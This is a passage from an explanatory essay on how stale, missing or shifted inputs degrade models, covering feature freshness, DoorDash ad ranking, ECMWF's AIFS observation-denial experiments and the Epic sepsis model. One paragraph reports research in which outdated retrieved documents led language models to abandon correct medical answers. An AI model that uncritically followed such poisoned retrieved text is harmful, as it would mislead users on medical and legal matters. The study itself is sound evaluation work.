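A freshness limit that is safe under light load can fail when load rises. In another simulation, Rajula had many entities share a pool of workers that could do 20 recounts a second, and kept m at 0.70, where the error had been 0.4%. Once recounts arrived faster than the workers could do them, a queue formed and the waiting time added to every feature's age. The error rose to 92%, and all five features were late on every request. The slowest feature's limit was only about 2.5 seconds above its minimum age, so a queue that kept growing would eventually make it late. The waiting policy again degraded more gradually.

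Wooders, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *RALF*, found the same kind of backlog in Flink, a widely used stream processor. Each update to a feature took about 0.3 seconds, so one process could handle three or four a second. When there were too many machines to track, the features grew steadily staler, and prediction error tended to rise with staleness. Their system learns from the model's errors which features most need refreshing and updates those first, which reduced prediction error by up to 32.7% in an anomaly-detection test. This seems to use limited capacity better than a uniform age limit, but it requires the true outcomes to arrive quickly.

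Rajula acknowledges the study's limits. The events were synthetic, the main tests followed a single entity, and the decision rule was fixed. A trained model might depend heavily on a late feature or hardly use it, so the error rates are weak evidence of any real model's accuracy. The frequent requests also make the fallback look better, because they keep the last value that was in time recent. If a bank sees a card only once a week, that value could be a week old. A fixed lag also doesn't describe every stream. Zhu and colleagues report that at ByteDance, signals about how people watched long videos may arrive minutes or hours late. A watermark that trails by 15 seconds would have passed them long before.

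### Late features in production

DoorDash, a food delivery company, has measured how much late features degrade a live system, with delays of days instead of seconds. *How to investigate the online vs offline performance for DNN models* (Song, Miao and Kumar, 2024) describes a new model for ranking restaurant ads, with more than 40 added features. In offline tests, the new model's AUC (the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure) was 2.1% better than the existing model's. When it scored live traffic in a trial, its AUC was 1.8% worse.

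To check whether customers had changed between the offline test in June and the trial in September, the engineers rebuilt the new features for the September traffic in the same way as for training. The model regained almost all of its advantage, at 2.05%. A later paper, *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last-mile Delivery Marketplace* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025), gives the figure as 2.45%. Customers had not changed enough to matter, so the problem was in the features.

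The training data paired each ad with feature values from the day before, but in live use most values were two or three days old. The store also never removed old entries, so when the pipeline had no new value for a customer, the model received an old one where the training data had a blank. The engineers estimated that for one feature, which described a customer's last three months with a particular restaurant, 45.6% of the values served were old values that should have been blank.

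The quick fix was to build the training data with realistic delays, which cut the gap between offline and live AUC from 4.3% to 0.76%. This made the offline test a better guide to live performance and let the model learn how much weight to give old values, but the values were no newer. The engineers also found that offline AUC fell as the delay grew, with the largest drop between one day and two. Saving the values served in production would also close the remaining gap, but engineers would have to wait for data to accumulate before training on a new feature.

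Sometimes a delay of several days does little harm. At Yandex, a large model summarizes each user's long history in advance, and a small one reads the latest events when a request arrives. Ovchinnikov and colleagues found that using a summary five days late reduced a gain of roughly 12 percentage points by only 0.38, while using a six-month-old model reduced it by 3.40. A summary of thousands of past actions changes slowly, and the small model covers the most recent ones. At DoorDash, 35.7% of a one-day feature's values changed from one day to the next, compared with about 10% or less for most features covering longer periods. A sensible age limit therefore depends on how quickly the true value changes, and a single limit for every feature will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

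### Out-of-date documents

Language models have a similar problem when a program retrieves documents and adds them to the user's question, because the documents may be out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases of reversed official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They first asked each model the questions without any documents, then repeated the ones it got right with one outdated document attached.

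In the medical tests, the document led a Llama model to abandon 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model to abandon 37%, although neither was told to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. These higher figures partly measure obedience, so the first two are a better guide to the danger. Most of the experiments used open models from 2024. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.5 also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a stress test.

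Giving a model an outdated document can be worse than giving it none. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on facts that had changed in Wikipedia. The models tended to abstain when they had no relevant passage, but often gave a confident wrong answer when they had only an outdated one. The prompts included the current date and each document's date, with an instruction to prefer the latest information.

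To test the effect of dates more directly, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the document's advice was sometimes still valid and sometimes not. The models' answers changed little. But when the prompt also included the date the advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

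An age limit would be a poor substitute for this information, because a guideline may still apply after ten years or stop applying within a month. When the dates were accurate, ranking newer documents higher did reduce the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

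## Weather forecasting when observations are withheld

Most of DoorDash's features did arrive, though late. Weather forecasters have long studied the effect of losing a whole type of data by rerunning old forecasts without it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) issues global forecasts from two models, one based on the equations of physics and the other a neural network. ECMWF's *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026) describes the effects of withholding the same observations from both.

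### How observations become a starting state

Each model needs a starting value for temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at every point on a global grid. Observations alone cannot supply these values, because most weather balloons are launched from land and many satellite instruments measure only radiation. ECMWF therefore combines the observations with a short forecast from the previous starting state, called the background.

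Its method, 4D-Var, handles 12 hours of observations at a time. It searches for the state at the beginning of that period that best fits both the background and the observations. If we ignore correlations between errors, it minimises

J(x) = (x − b)² / σ_b² + Σ (yᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where b is the background, yᵢ is an observation, hᵢ(x) is the value the physics model predicts for that observation when it starts from x, and each σ is the typical size of an error. Forecasters call the resulting grid the analysis.

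Suppose the background gives 10 °C for a town, a weather station there reports 12 °C, and the two are equally reliable. The analysis is then 11 °C, or 10 °C if the report is missing. The grid is complete either way, so the grid alone doesn't show that a report is missing. The background serves as a fallback value, and it is much better than zero or an average because it carries information forward from earlier observations. But if the station is down for weeks, each background starts from an analysis made without the station's readings, and the physics model's systematic errors can carry forward and build up in the grid.

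ECMWF's physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), helps produce the analysis and then makes forecasts from it. The neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), starts from the same analysis and has been in operational use since February 2025. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago as input, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses its own predictions as inputs for the next step (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025).

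ECMWF first trained AIFS on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that relies on a 2016 version of the physics model, IFS. It then fine-tuned version 1.1 on the operational analyses from January 2016 to January 2023, according to *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026). AIFS therefore depends on the physics model both for its training data and for the start of every forecast.

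### The denial experiments

ECMWF reran two seasons, June to August 2022 and December 2022 to February 2023. A control run used all the usual observations, and four other runs each left out one type: conventional observations (from weather stations, ships, buoys, aircraft and balloons), microwave satellite readings, infrared satellite readings, or radio occultation data, which record how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites.

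IFS and AIFS then made ten-day forecasts from the same five sets of analyses. The researchers did not fine-tune AIFS on the reduced analyses. They scored all the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analyses, starting at day 2 because very short forecasts can share errors with those operational analyses.

With all observations available, AIFS was clearly more accurate than IFS in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Its errors in the middle and upper troposphere were mostly 10% to 25% lower. At day 5, AIFS led by about half a day in the Northern Hemisphere, a day in the Southern Hemisphere and a day and a half in the tropics. A half-day lead means that the AIFS forecast for day 5 was about as accurate as the IFS forecast for day 4½.

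Both models got worse by broadly similar amounts when observations were missing, though AIFS usually got worse by more than IFS. Losing conventional data did the most harm in the Northern Hemisphere, which has most of the stations and balloons, while losing microwave data did the most harm in the Southern Hemisphere. The difference between the models was largest in the tropics, where withholding conventional, microwave or infrared data raised the day 5 error in high-altitude winds by at least twice as large a percentage in AIFS as in IFS. The damage also lasted longer in AIFS.

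Radio occultation was the exception. Losing it affected both models similarly in the troposphere but hurt IFS much more in the stratosphere. The stratospheric result doesn't really count in AIFS's favour, because that version of AIFS had only one level in the upper part of its grid, at 50 hPa, and mostly forecast that level worse than IFS did, so it had less accuracy to lose.

AIFS lost at most about six hours of forecast skill at day 5. In the Northern Hemisphere, AIFS without any conventional observations would therefore still have been about six hours ahead of IFS with all of them. ECMWF concludes that AIFS's greater vulnerability is "not dramatic" and is outweighed by its better overall performance. This seems right for averages over a season and a hemisphere.

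However, the fine-tuning data for AIFS ran to January 2023 and overlapped with most of the test period. Some of its lead over IFS could therefore come from having trained on the same weather. Scoring February 2023 separately would be an easy first check, since it is the only month clearly outside the fine-tuning data.

### Why AIFS lost more

ECMWF offers two explanations. The first is that AIFS adds less error of its own, so errors in the starting state matter more. Suppose that the error at day 5 has one part, A, that comes from the starting state and another, M, that comes from the model's own flaws. If the two are independent, the total error E satisfies

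E² = A² + M²

Let A be 3 for both models. If M is 4 for IFS, its total error is 5. If AIFS has a total error of 4, which is 20% lower, its M must be about 2.65. Suppose missing observations raise A from 3 to 3.3. The total error then rises by 3.7% in IFS and by 5.7% in AIFS, even though both models start from the same state and unfamiliar inputs add no extra error to AIFS.

For small changes, the percentage loss is inversely proportional to the square of a model's original error, so an error 10% to 25% lower makes the percentage loss 1.2 to 1.8 times as large. AIFS's error would have to be 29% lower to double it. Under these simple assumptions, the first explanation could account for much of the difference between the models, but perhaps not all of it in the tropics.

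The pattern of losses supports this explanation. AIFS's extra losses were largest in the tropics, where its lead over IFS was also largest. Its percentage lead was typically twice as large in June to August as in December to February, and withholding observations also did more harm in June to August.

The second explanation is distribution shift. Without some of its usual observations, 4D-Var produces analyses with different statistics from those in AIFS's training data. IFS applies the same equations to any starting state, but AIFS learned its rules from examples. (A biased analysis changes P(y | x) as well as P(x). If the analysis is too cold, the same grid of temperatures now precedes warmer weather than it did in training.)

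The analyses changed most when conventional data were withheld. Average sea-level pressure fell by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes, and parts of the lower tropical atmosphere became more than 0.4 °C cooler. Temperatures and winds also became less variable over much of the troposphere. Withholding any other type of observation usually changed average tropospheric temperatures by less than 0.2 °C. AIFS's extra degradation was also largest and most consistent without conventional data, as expected under the second explanation. But the analyses changed in both seasons, so these changes do not explain why AIFS degraded more in June to August.

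ECMWF thinks that less accurate analyses and distribution shift both contribute to the worse forecasts, and that distribution shift may dominate where the analyses changed most. The denial experiments alone are weak evidence for this, because withholding an important type of observation makes the analysis both less accurate and less like the model's training data. In 2026, ECMWF made a change that provides a better test, because it made the analysis more accurate but less like the training data.

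### A better analysis that made AIFS worse

ECMWF calls each major version of IFS a cycle. On May 12, 2026, it replaced cycle 49r1 with cycle 50r1, which has new ocean and sea-ice models. The new cycle also links the ocean and atmosphere more closely when producing the analysis, according to *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025). The new analysis was more accurate, and IFS's forecasts improved.

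Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that AIFS's forecasts got worse in tests with the new analysis, with errors in temperature two metres above the ground rising by up to 20%. If errors in the starting state were AIFS's only problem, a more accurate analysis should have improved its forecasts. The result is strong evidence that unfamiliar inputs alone can harm AIFS's forecasts, though it doesn't show how much harm they did in the denial experiments.

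Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started several other machine-learning models from the new analysis over two months in early 2026. Overall, the change made little difference to forecasts from Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet, but forecasts from Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and AIFS got worse. Developers had fine-tuned only the three models whose forecasts got worse. Fine-tuning improves forecasts by fitting a model closely to one kind of analysis, which seems to make the model more sensitive to changes in the analysis. However, five models are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. The researchers also scored the upper-air forecasts against the matching version of the analysis, so the reference changed along with the starting state.

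To adapt AIFS, ECMWF had five months of data from prototypes of the new cycle. Its engineers first tried using only those data in the final stage of training. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new conditions properly, depending on the learning rate. Mixing the prototype data with older operational analyses worked better, and ECMWF released the resulting model, AIFS v2, on the same day as the new cycle.

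Even after the repair, errors in Arctic temperatures near the ground were up to 30% larger for AIFS v2 with the new analysis than for the old model with the old analysis. The difference was less evident when the researchers scored the forecasts against observations. Clare and colleagues suggest that the model had too few examples of winter sea ice. The prototype data covered mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024, so they included only one month of Arctic winter.

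The first operational version of AIFS produced blobs of unphysical rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) calls "rain pox". One cause was a change in soil moisture in the starting state after an earlier IFS upgrade. ECMWF (2026) tells users that future IFS cycles will very probably require an AIFS upgrade. An upstream team can therefore break this model by improving its own product, and its usual check, whether the analysis has become more accurate, would not catch the problem.

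### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) instead point to errors in the starting state. In *HealDA*, they built a neural network that produces an analysis directly from observations, then used its output to start three machine-learning forecast models that had never trained on it. The forecasts lost less than a day of skill compared with forecasts started from ERA5. In FourCastNet3, the model they examined most closely, the errors started larger but grew no faster than usual after the first day. The study found little evidence that an unfamiliar starting state makes errors grow faster.

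That result may not carry over to AIFS. For example, Gupta and colleagues used the pretrained version of Aurora, which lacks the fine-tuning that Ben Bouallègue and colleagues associate with sensitivity to the starting analysis.

ECMWF proposes fine-tuning AIFS on the analyses from each denial experiment as a more direct test. Any accuracy the model regains would point to distribution shift, while any remaining loss would point to missing information about the weather, which retraining cannot restore. Each experiment has produced only six months of analyses, so the researchers would need to run the experiments longer to have separate data for training and testing.

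Even this test would not separate the explanations perfectly. If the tropics are consistently 0.4 °C too cold in the reduced analyses, that is both an error in the starting state and a change in the inputs' statistics, and a fine-tuned AIFS could learn to correct it. The experiment would instead separate systematic errors, which a model can learn, from errors that vary unpredictably from day to day. That distinction may be more useful to an engineer deciding whether to retrain after losing a data source.

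### Models that read observations directly

AIFS never receives inputs with gaps, because the analysis has already filled them. ECMWF is also developing AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), which lacks this protection. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes a version that learns only from observations and starts its forecasts from them, without a physics model at any stage.

McNally, Alexe and colleagues (2025) ran the first denial experiments on AI-DOP in *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone*, covering June to August 2022. They trained it with all its observation types and withheld data only when it made forecasts. Withholding data degraded its forecasts by up to about 100 times as much as those of IFS. At that extreme, a missing source that raised IFS's error by 1% could double AI-DOP's. The researchers concluded that AI-DOP could not forecast temperature at all without conventional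 data.

McNally and colleagues suspected that AI-DOP relied too heavily on microwave data and made poorer use of the remaining observations when some were missing. It also had fewer substitutes for missing data. IFS used infrared data from five sounders, instruments that measure temperature and humidity at different heights, with 135 to 220 channels each. AI-DOP used 17 channels from one sounder and no radio occultation data. The comparison was therefore not quite fair, and McNally and colleagues expected later versions to give different results. AI-DOP also had no initial lead over IFS to offset its losses. In 2025, its forecasts above the surface were still one to two days behind those of IFS, according to ECMWF (2025).

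McNally and colleagues also found that training on an instrument's data can improve forecasts even after the data stop. They trained two versions of AI-DOP, one with data from a microwave instrument on the Metop-A satellite and one without, and tested both on a period when the instrument supplied no data. The version trained with the instrument's data made better forecasts, presumably because it had learned more about how the atmosphere behaves.

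HealDA, built by Gupta and colleagues, also takes observations directly as input, but real gaps in the data degraded its output much less. During 2022, some microwave data were missing, sometimes for weeks. Its analysis error rose by about 5% to 10% for most quantities, with larger swings for geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure levels.

HealDA divides the globe into 49,152 pixels. It enters zeros where an instrument has no reading for a pixel, and supplies a mask that is 1 where there is a reading and 0 where there is not. The network can therefore distinguish a missing value from a real zero, which avoids the ambiguity that made the imaginary bank's crashed counter so harmful. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes another system, in which a withheld instrument produces exactly the same signal as a natural gap between satellite passes, so that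 signal appeared many times in the network's training data.

Gupta and colleagues credit the mask for HealDA's robustness, but the outages can't isolate its effect. The available instruments changed over the training period, 2000 to 2021, so the network also trained on many examples with missing instruments. Testing a version without the mask, using the same training data and outages, would show whether the mask or the training data mattered more. Unlike 4D-Var, HealDA has no background forecast to carry older information forward, so a long outage hurts it more.

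The best result comes from ObsCast, a system that forecasts weather near the ground up to 18 hours ahead over the United States or Europe. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) randomly withheld data from some US weather stations when ObsCast made forecasts. Withholding 30% of the stations barely changed its errors. Withholding 50% raised them modestly, but ObsCast was still much more accurate than HRRR, the US government's high-resolution physics model.

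This test was much gentler than AI-DOP's. By 2024, about 23,000 stations in the continental US reported temperature, so when half are removed at random, most of the missing stations still have working ones nearby. ObsCast also kept all its satellite, radar and balloon data, whereas AI-DOP lost every observation of a given type at once. ObsCast would probably have done considerably worse if Zhao and colleagues had withheld all its stations, or all those in one state.

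Training with hidden inputs may also have helped ObsCast, but less directly. The system has one network that turns observations into a grid and another that makes forecasts. Zhao and colleagues randomly hid stations while training the first network, and they trained the second to predict the first one's output. They describe no such hiding for the forecasting network, which is the one they tested. That network receives a zero for a missing value, but zero can also be a real reading because the inputs run from −1 to 1. Redundancy among the stations is therefore a better-supported explanation for this result than training with hidden inputs.

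The team's earlier system, OMG-HD, showed a similar pattern. When Zhao, Bian and colleagues (2024) withheld between 5% and 50% of stations, its performance declined only slightly, although it no longer beat HRRR at every hour for temperature and wind.

The opposite problem can occur when an instrument works but the training data contain few of its readings, usually because the satellite is new. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses physical models to simulate what three kinds of instrument would have recorded before June 2023. Training on these simulated readings gives the network a longer and more consistent history to learn from, but it receives real readings in use, so any difference between the two becomes a training-serving skew.

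### Fewer weather balloons over the United States

Real losses of observations are usually smaller and less tidy than those in these experiments. The US National Weather Service normally launches balloons every 12 hours from sites across the country. In March 2025, it reduced launches because of staff shortages after federal layoffs, according to *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs* (Pillion, 2025). The service lost about 15% of its staff that year, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*, and in 2026 it was hiring hundreds of entry-level employees.

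The gaps lasted until late 2026. On November 4, Gerard (2026) reported in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* that normal launches were resuming after large parts of the country, particularly the centre and west, had been missing the morning launch that international standards require. Staff shortages had delayed or cancelled some flights, and maintenance problems had closed some sites for long periods. CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* reports that the service told offices nationwide to return to the schedule from before the 2025 cuts. Any site with broken equipment would still need repairs before it could comply.

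None of these reports measures how much the missing balloons reduced forecast accuracy. In Pillion's article, the president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compares the network to a steel building and warns, "Nobody can say how many bolts you can leave out or remove" before it becomes unsafe. The warning is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of a particular loss in accuracy.

ECMWF tested a far larger loss of observations. When it removed the data from every balloon, aircraft, ship, buoy and weather station in the world, AIFS lost about six hours of skill at day 5 in the Northern Hemisphere. The US reductions affected only some of one country's balloons, so their average effect on ECMWF's five-day forecasts was probably much smaller. But an average over a hemisphere and a season is a poor guide to the effect on a particular storm's forecast when the storm formed where balloons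 were missing, or on tomorrow's forecast for Denver.

ObsCast's result is not much reassurance either, because Zhao and colleagues removed surface stations at random and left the balloon data alone. The missing US balloon launches were concentrated in certain regions and at one time of day, so the nearest substitutes were often missing too. AIFS may also have had little training on data from the thinner network. ECMWF used analyses ending in 2024, before the cuts, to fine-tune the version of AIFS v2 that produces sets of alternative forecasts.

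To estimate how much the missing balloon flights hurt forecasts, researchers could take an earlier year with a full set of launches, withhold the flights that the service later cut, and rerun both IFS and AIFS. They cannot add the missing flights to the 2025 and 2026 forecasts because nobody launched those balloons.

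## Hospital sepsis alerts when the patients changed

In spring 2020, COVID-19 changed which patients were in hospital beds. The change was less obvious to hospitals than a missed balloon launch is to weather forecasters, because hospital record systems kept supplying data as usual. A widely used model for detecting sepsis began to raise many more alerts, and the University of Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off.

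Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect sepsis before it becomes obvious.

### From patient record to alert

Epic Systems, which sells the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use, released version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. That version is a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the imaginary bank's fraud model. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked at Michigan. Every 20 minutes, the model used each patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. A hospital committee had chosen that threshold from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

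The inputs come from many upstream sources. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, list the inputs to version 2 as age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines, procedures and past use of care. These inputs describe both the patient's body and the staff's decisions about care.

After an alert, a nurse or doctor has to look at the patient and decide whether to order tests or start antibiotics. A lower alert threshold catches more cases of sepsis but takes up more staff time, and staff who see too many false alarms may start to ignore alerts.

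### Fewer patients, more alerts

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted version 1's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, while the number of daily alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

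That share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of their healthier patients were gone. If only patients without alerts had left, the share would have risen to 14% with no additional alerts. At least 410 more alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores among those who stayed.

Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. The hospital later went back to version 1 until version 2 replaced it in late 2024.

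How many of the additional alerts were wrong is less clear. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that turned the model off, so they knew the case well. But the 24-hospital study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and COVID-19 can cause sepsis, so some of the additional alerts may have been correct. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of infected patients' stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022.

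An alert for one of those patients was correct in a sense, but many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. Whether this was concept drift depends on which kinds of sepsis the label includes. If it includes only bacterial sepsis, the concept had drifted, because a fever had become weaker evidence for it. The relation between inputs and outcome may have changed much less if the label includes any sepsis.

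### The same model with different patients

A model's sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who get an alert, and its specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not. If *p* is the proportion of patients with sepsis, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

share of alerts that are true = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that, at one threshold, version 2 had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and that 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. The first row of the table applies these values to 1,000 patients. In the other rows, 350 patients without sepsis have stayed away, and the same 33 patients with sepsis remain. The lower sensitivity and specificity in the last two rows are invented.

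| Situation | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual patients | 1,000 | 62% | 87.6% | 20 | 120 | 15% | 13 |
| Fewer patients without sepsis | 650 | 62% | 87.6% | 20 | 77 | 21% | 13 |
| Fewer patients, lower specificity | 650 | 62% | 75% | 20 | 154 | 12% | 13 |
| Fewer patients, lower sensitivity | 650 | 40% | 87.6% | 13 | 77 | 15% | 20 |

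In the second row, the alerts are more likely to be true, although the model is exactly as good as before. Conversely, in a hospital where only 1% of patients have sepsis, fewer than 5% of the same model's alerts would be true.

The third row looks more like 2020, with fewer patients but about a quarter more alerts. Specificity could fall like this if the remaining patients were sicker and their vital signs looked more like sepsis even when they did not have it. The problem in the last row would be harder for a hospital to notice. The model misses 20 cases instead of 13, but it sends fewer alerts than usual and the same share are true as in the first row, so the nurses have no new reason to complain.

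A rough calculation suggests that specificity did fall in 2020. If sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, the share of patients with alerts rises by (s + c − 1) percentage points for each point by which sepsis becomes more common. Kamran and colleagues' figures for whole hospital stays imply that version 1 had a sensitivity and a specificity of about 79% each. Sepsis would then have had to become more common by about 19 percentage points to explain the rise in alerts. That might have happened in the worst-hit hospitals, but it seems high for an average of 24. (The alert counts are for days, not whole stays, so the calculation is only a guide.)

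University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 was less accurate in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed shows the effect of the base rate, but real changes in patients will often change all three.

### Was the model accurate before the pandemic?

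Critics of the Epic model argue that it was poor from the start and that it got worse in 2020. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested version 1 of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. According to a summary from NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. The data came from 2018 and 2019, so COVID-19 cannot explain these results.

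Epic had reported much better accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. The choice of definition can greatly change measured accuracy. Dutta and colleagues scored the same version 2 predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

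Timing matters even more. Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted every prediction until discharge, 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also left out predictions made after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment. They suspected that the model was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicions. (Patients with sepsis also had less time to reach a high score before treatment, which may explain part of the fall.)

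Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the model in clinical settings and published on its benefits for patients. Both sides could be right, because an alert might speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis. But a model that mostly confirms suspicions is much less useful than you would expect from its AUC of 0.87.

None of these studies compares version 1's accuracy just before the pandemic with its accuracy during the first wave. The claim that it got worse in 2020 is based on the number of alerts and the judgement of people who worked with them. The claim is plausible, but nobody has shown how much accuracy fell.

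There is also no clear evidence of a lasting decline. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran version 1 silently alongside version 2 at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, no lower than at Michigan in 2018 and 2019, though the hospitals and the definition of sepsis differed.

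Version 2 did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. It replaces the single formula with many small decision trees, and each of the four systems tuned it on its own past patients. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a threshold that works in one hospital may be far off in another. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of patients with alerts had sepsis. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

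### When a missing test means something

Version 2 also depends on a complete blood count, a common laboratory test. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in the first hour if the patient doesn't have one. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without the test, so Wong, Currey and colleagues had to leave them out.

Delay explains those gaps, but a hospital record often lacks a test result because nobody thought the patient needed the test. This is called informative missingness, because the gap carries information about the patient. The imaginary bank's missing count carried no information about fraud, because the program would have crashed whether or not the payment was fraudulent.

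Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined whether the ordering of a laboratory test predicts three-year survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 tests, having had the test predicted survival whatever the result, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Most of these tests were associated with lower survival, but 22 were associated with higher survival, including some that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

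The time of a test also helped predict survival. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even when the count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

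Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, found a similar effect in a model that predicts whether patients at a Korean hospital will deteriorate. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the model. More than 80% of patients who stayed stable had no lactate result, compared with 7% of those who deteriorated. An experimental version that used only age and vital signs had an AUC of 0.831. Adding information on whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised the AUC to 0.849.

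When a patient has no earlier result for a test, the full model fills in a normal value. Its AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.883 when the researchers used more realistic estimates. Those estimates came from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, so using them presumably made untested patients look sicker than they were. A simple default can therefore work better than a careful estimate if it reflects why the value is missing.

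A model can mislead when the reason for ordering a test changes. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the rest. If 33 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, about 21% of those tested have it. The hospital then decides to test everyone on arrival. Only 3.3% of tested patients now have sepsis, but a test order still raises the model's estimate of risk. This is concept drift, even though the patients are no different and every test result is accurate.

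### New software, same heart rate

A change of record software can do even more damage. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues studied 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital that replaced its software in 2008 (*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, 2019). The old system recorded heart rate under the code 211, and the new one used 220045. A model trained on the old codes received a blank for heart rate, although nurses were still measuring it.

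The researchers trained models to predict death in intensive care and tested them on later years. After the switch, one model's AUC fell by as much as 0.29. They then had experts group the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical categories, so that both heart-rate codes went into the same feature. With these categories, the AUC fell by only 0.06.

Retraining every year on all past data was a poor substitute for matching the codes. Most models did not recover quickly, probably because most of their training data still used the old codes. A neural network with a method for handling missing values began to recover after about two years of new records.

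But matching codes doesn't remove every difference. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025) describes a team that carefully matched historical records to the live feed and still found that some features had different statistics in live use.

### Models followed for several years

When there is no sudden change such as a new record system, models often keep ranking patients well while their probabilities become unreliable. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) simulated five years of using a model to estimate each child's chance of admission at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The simulation used six years of records covering 409,307 emergency visits. Adding up the chances gave a forecast of how many beds the hospital would need that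 day.

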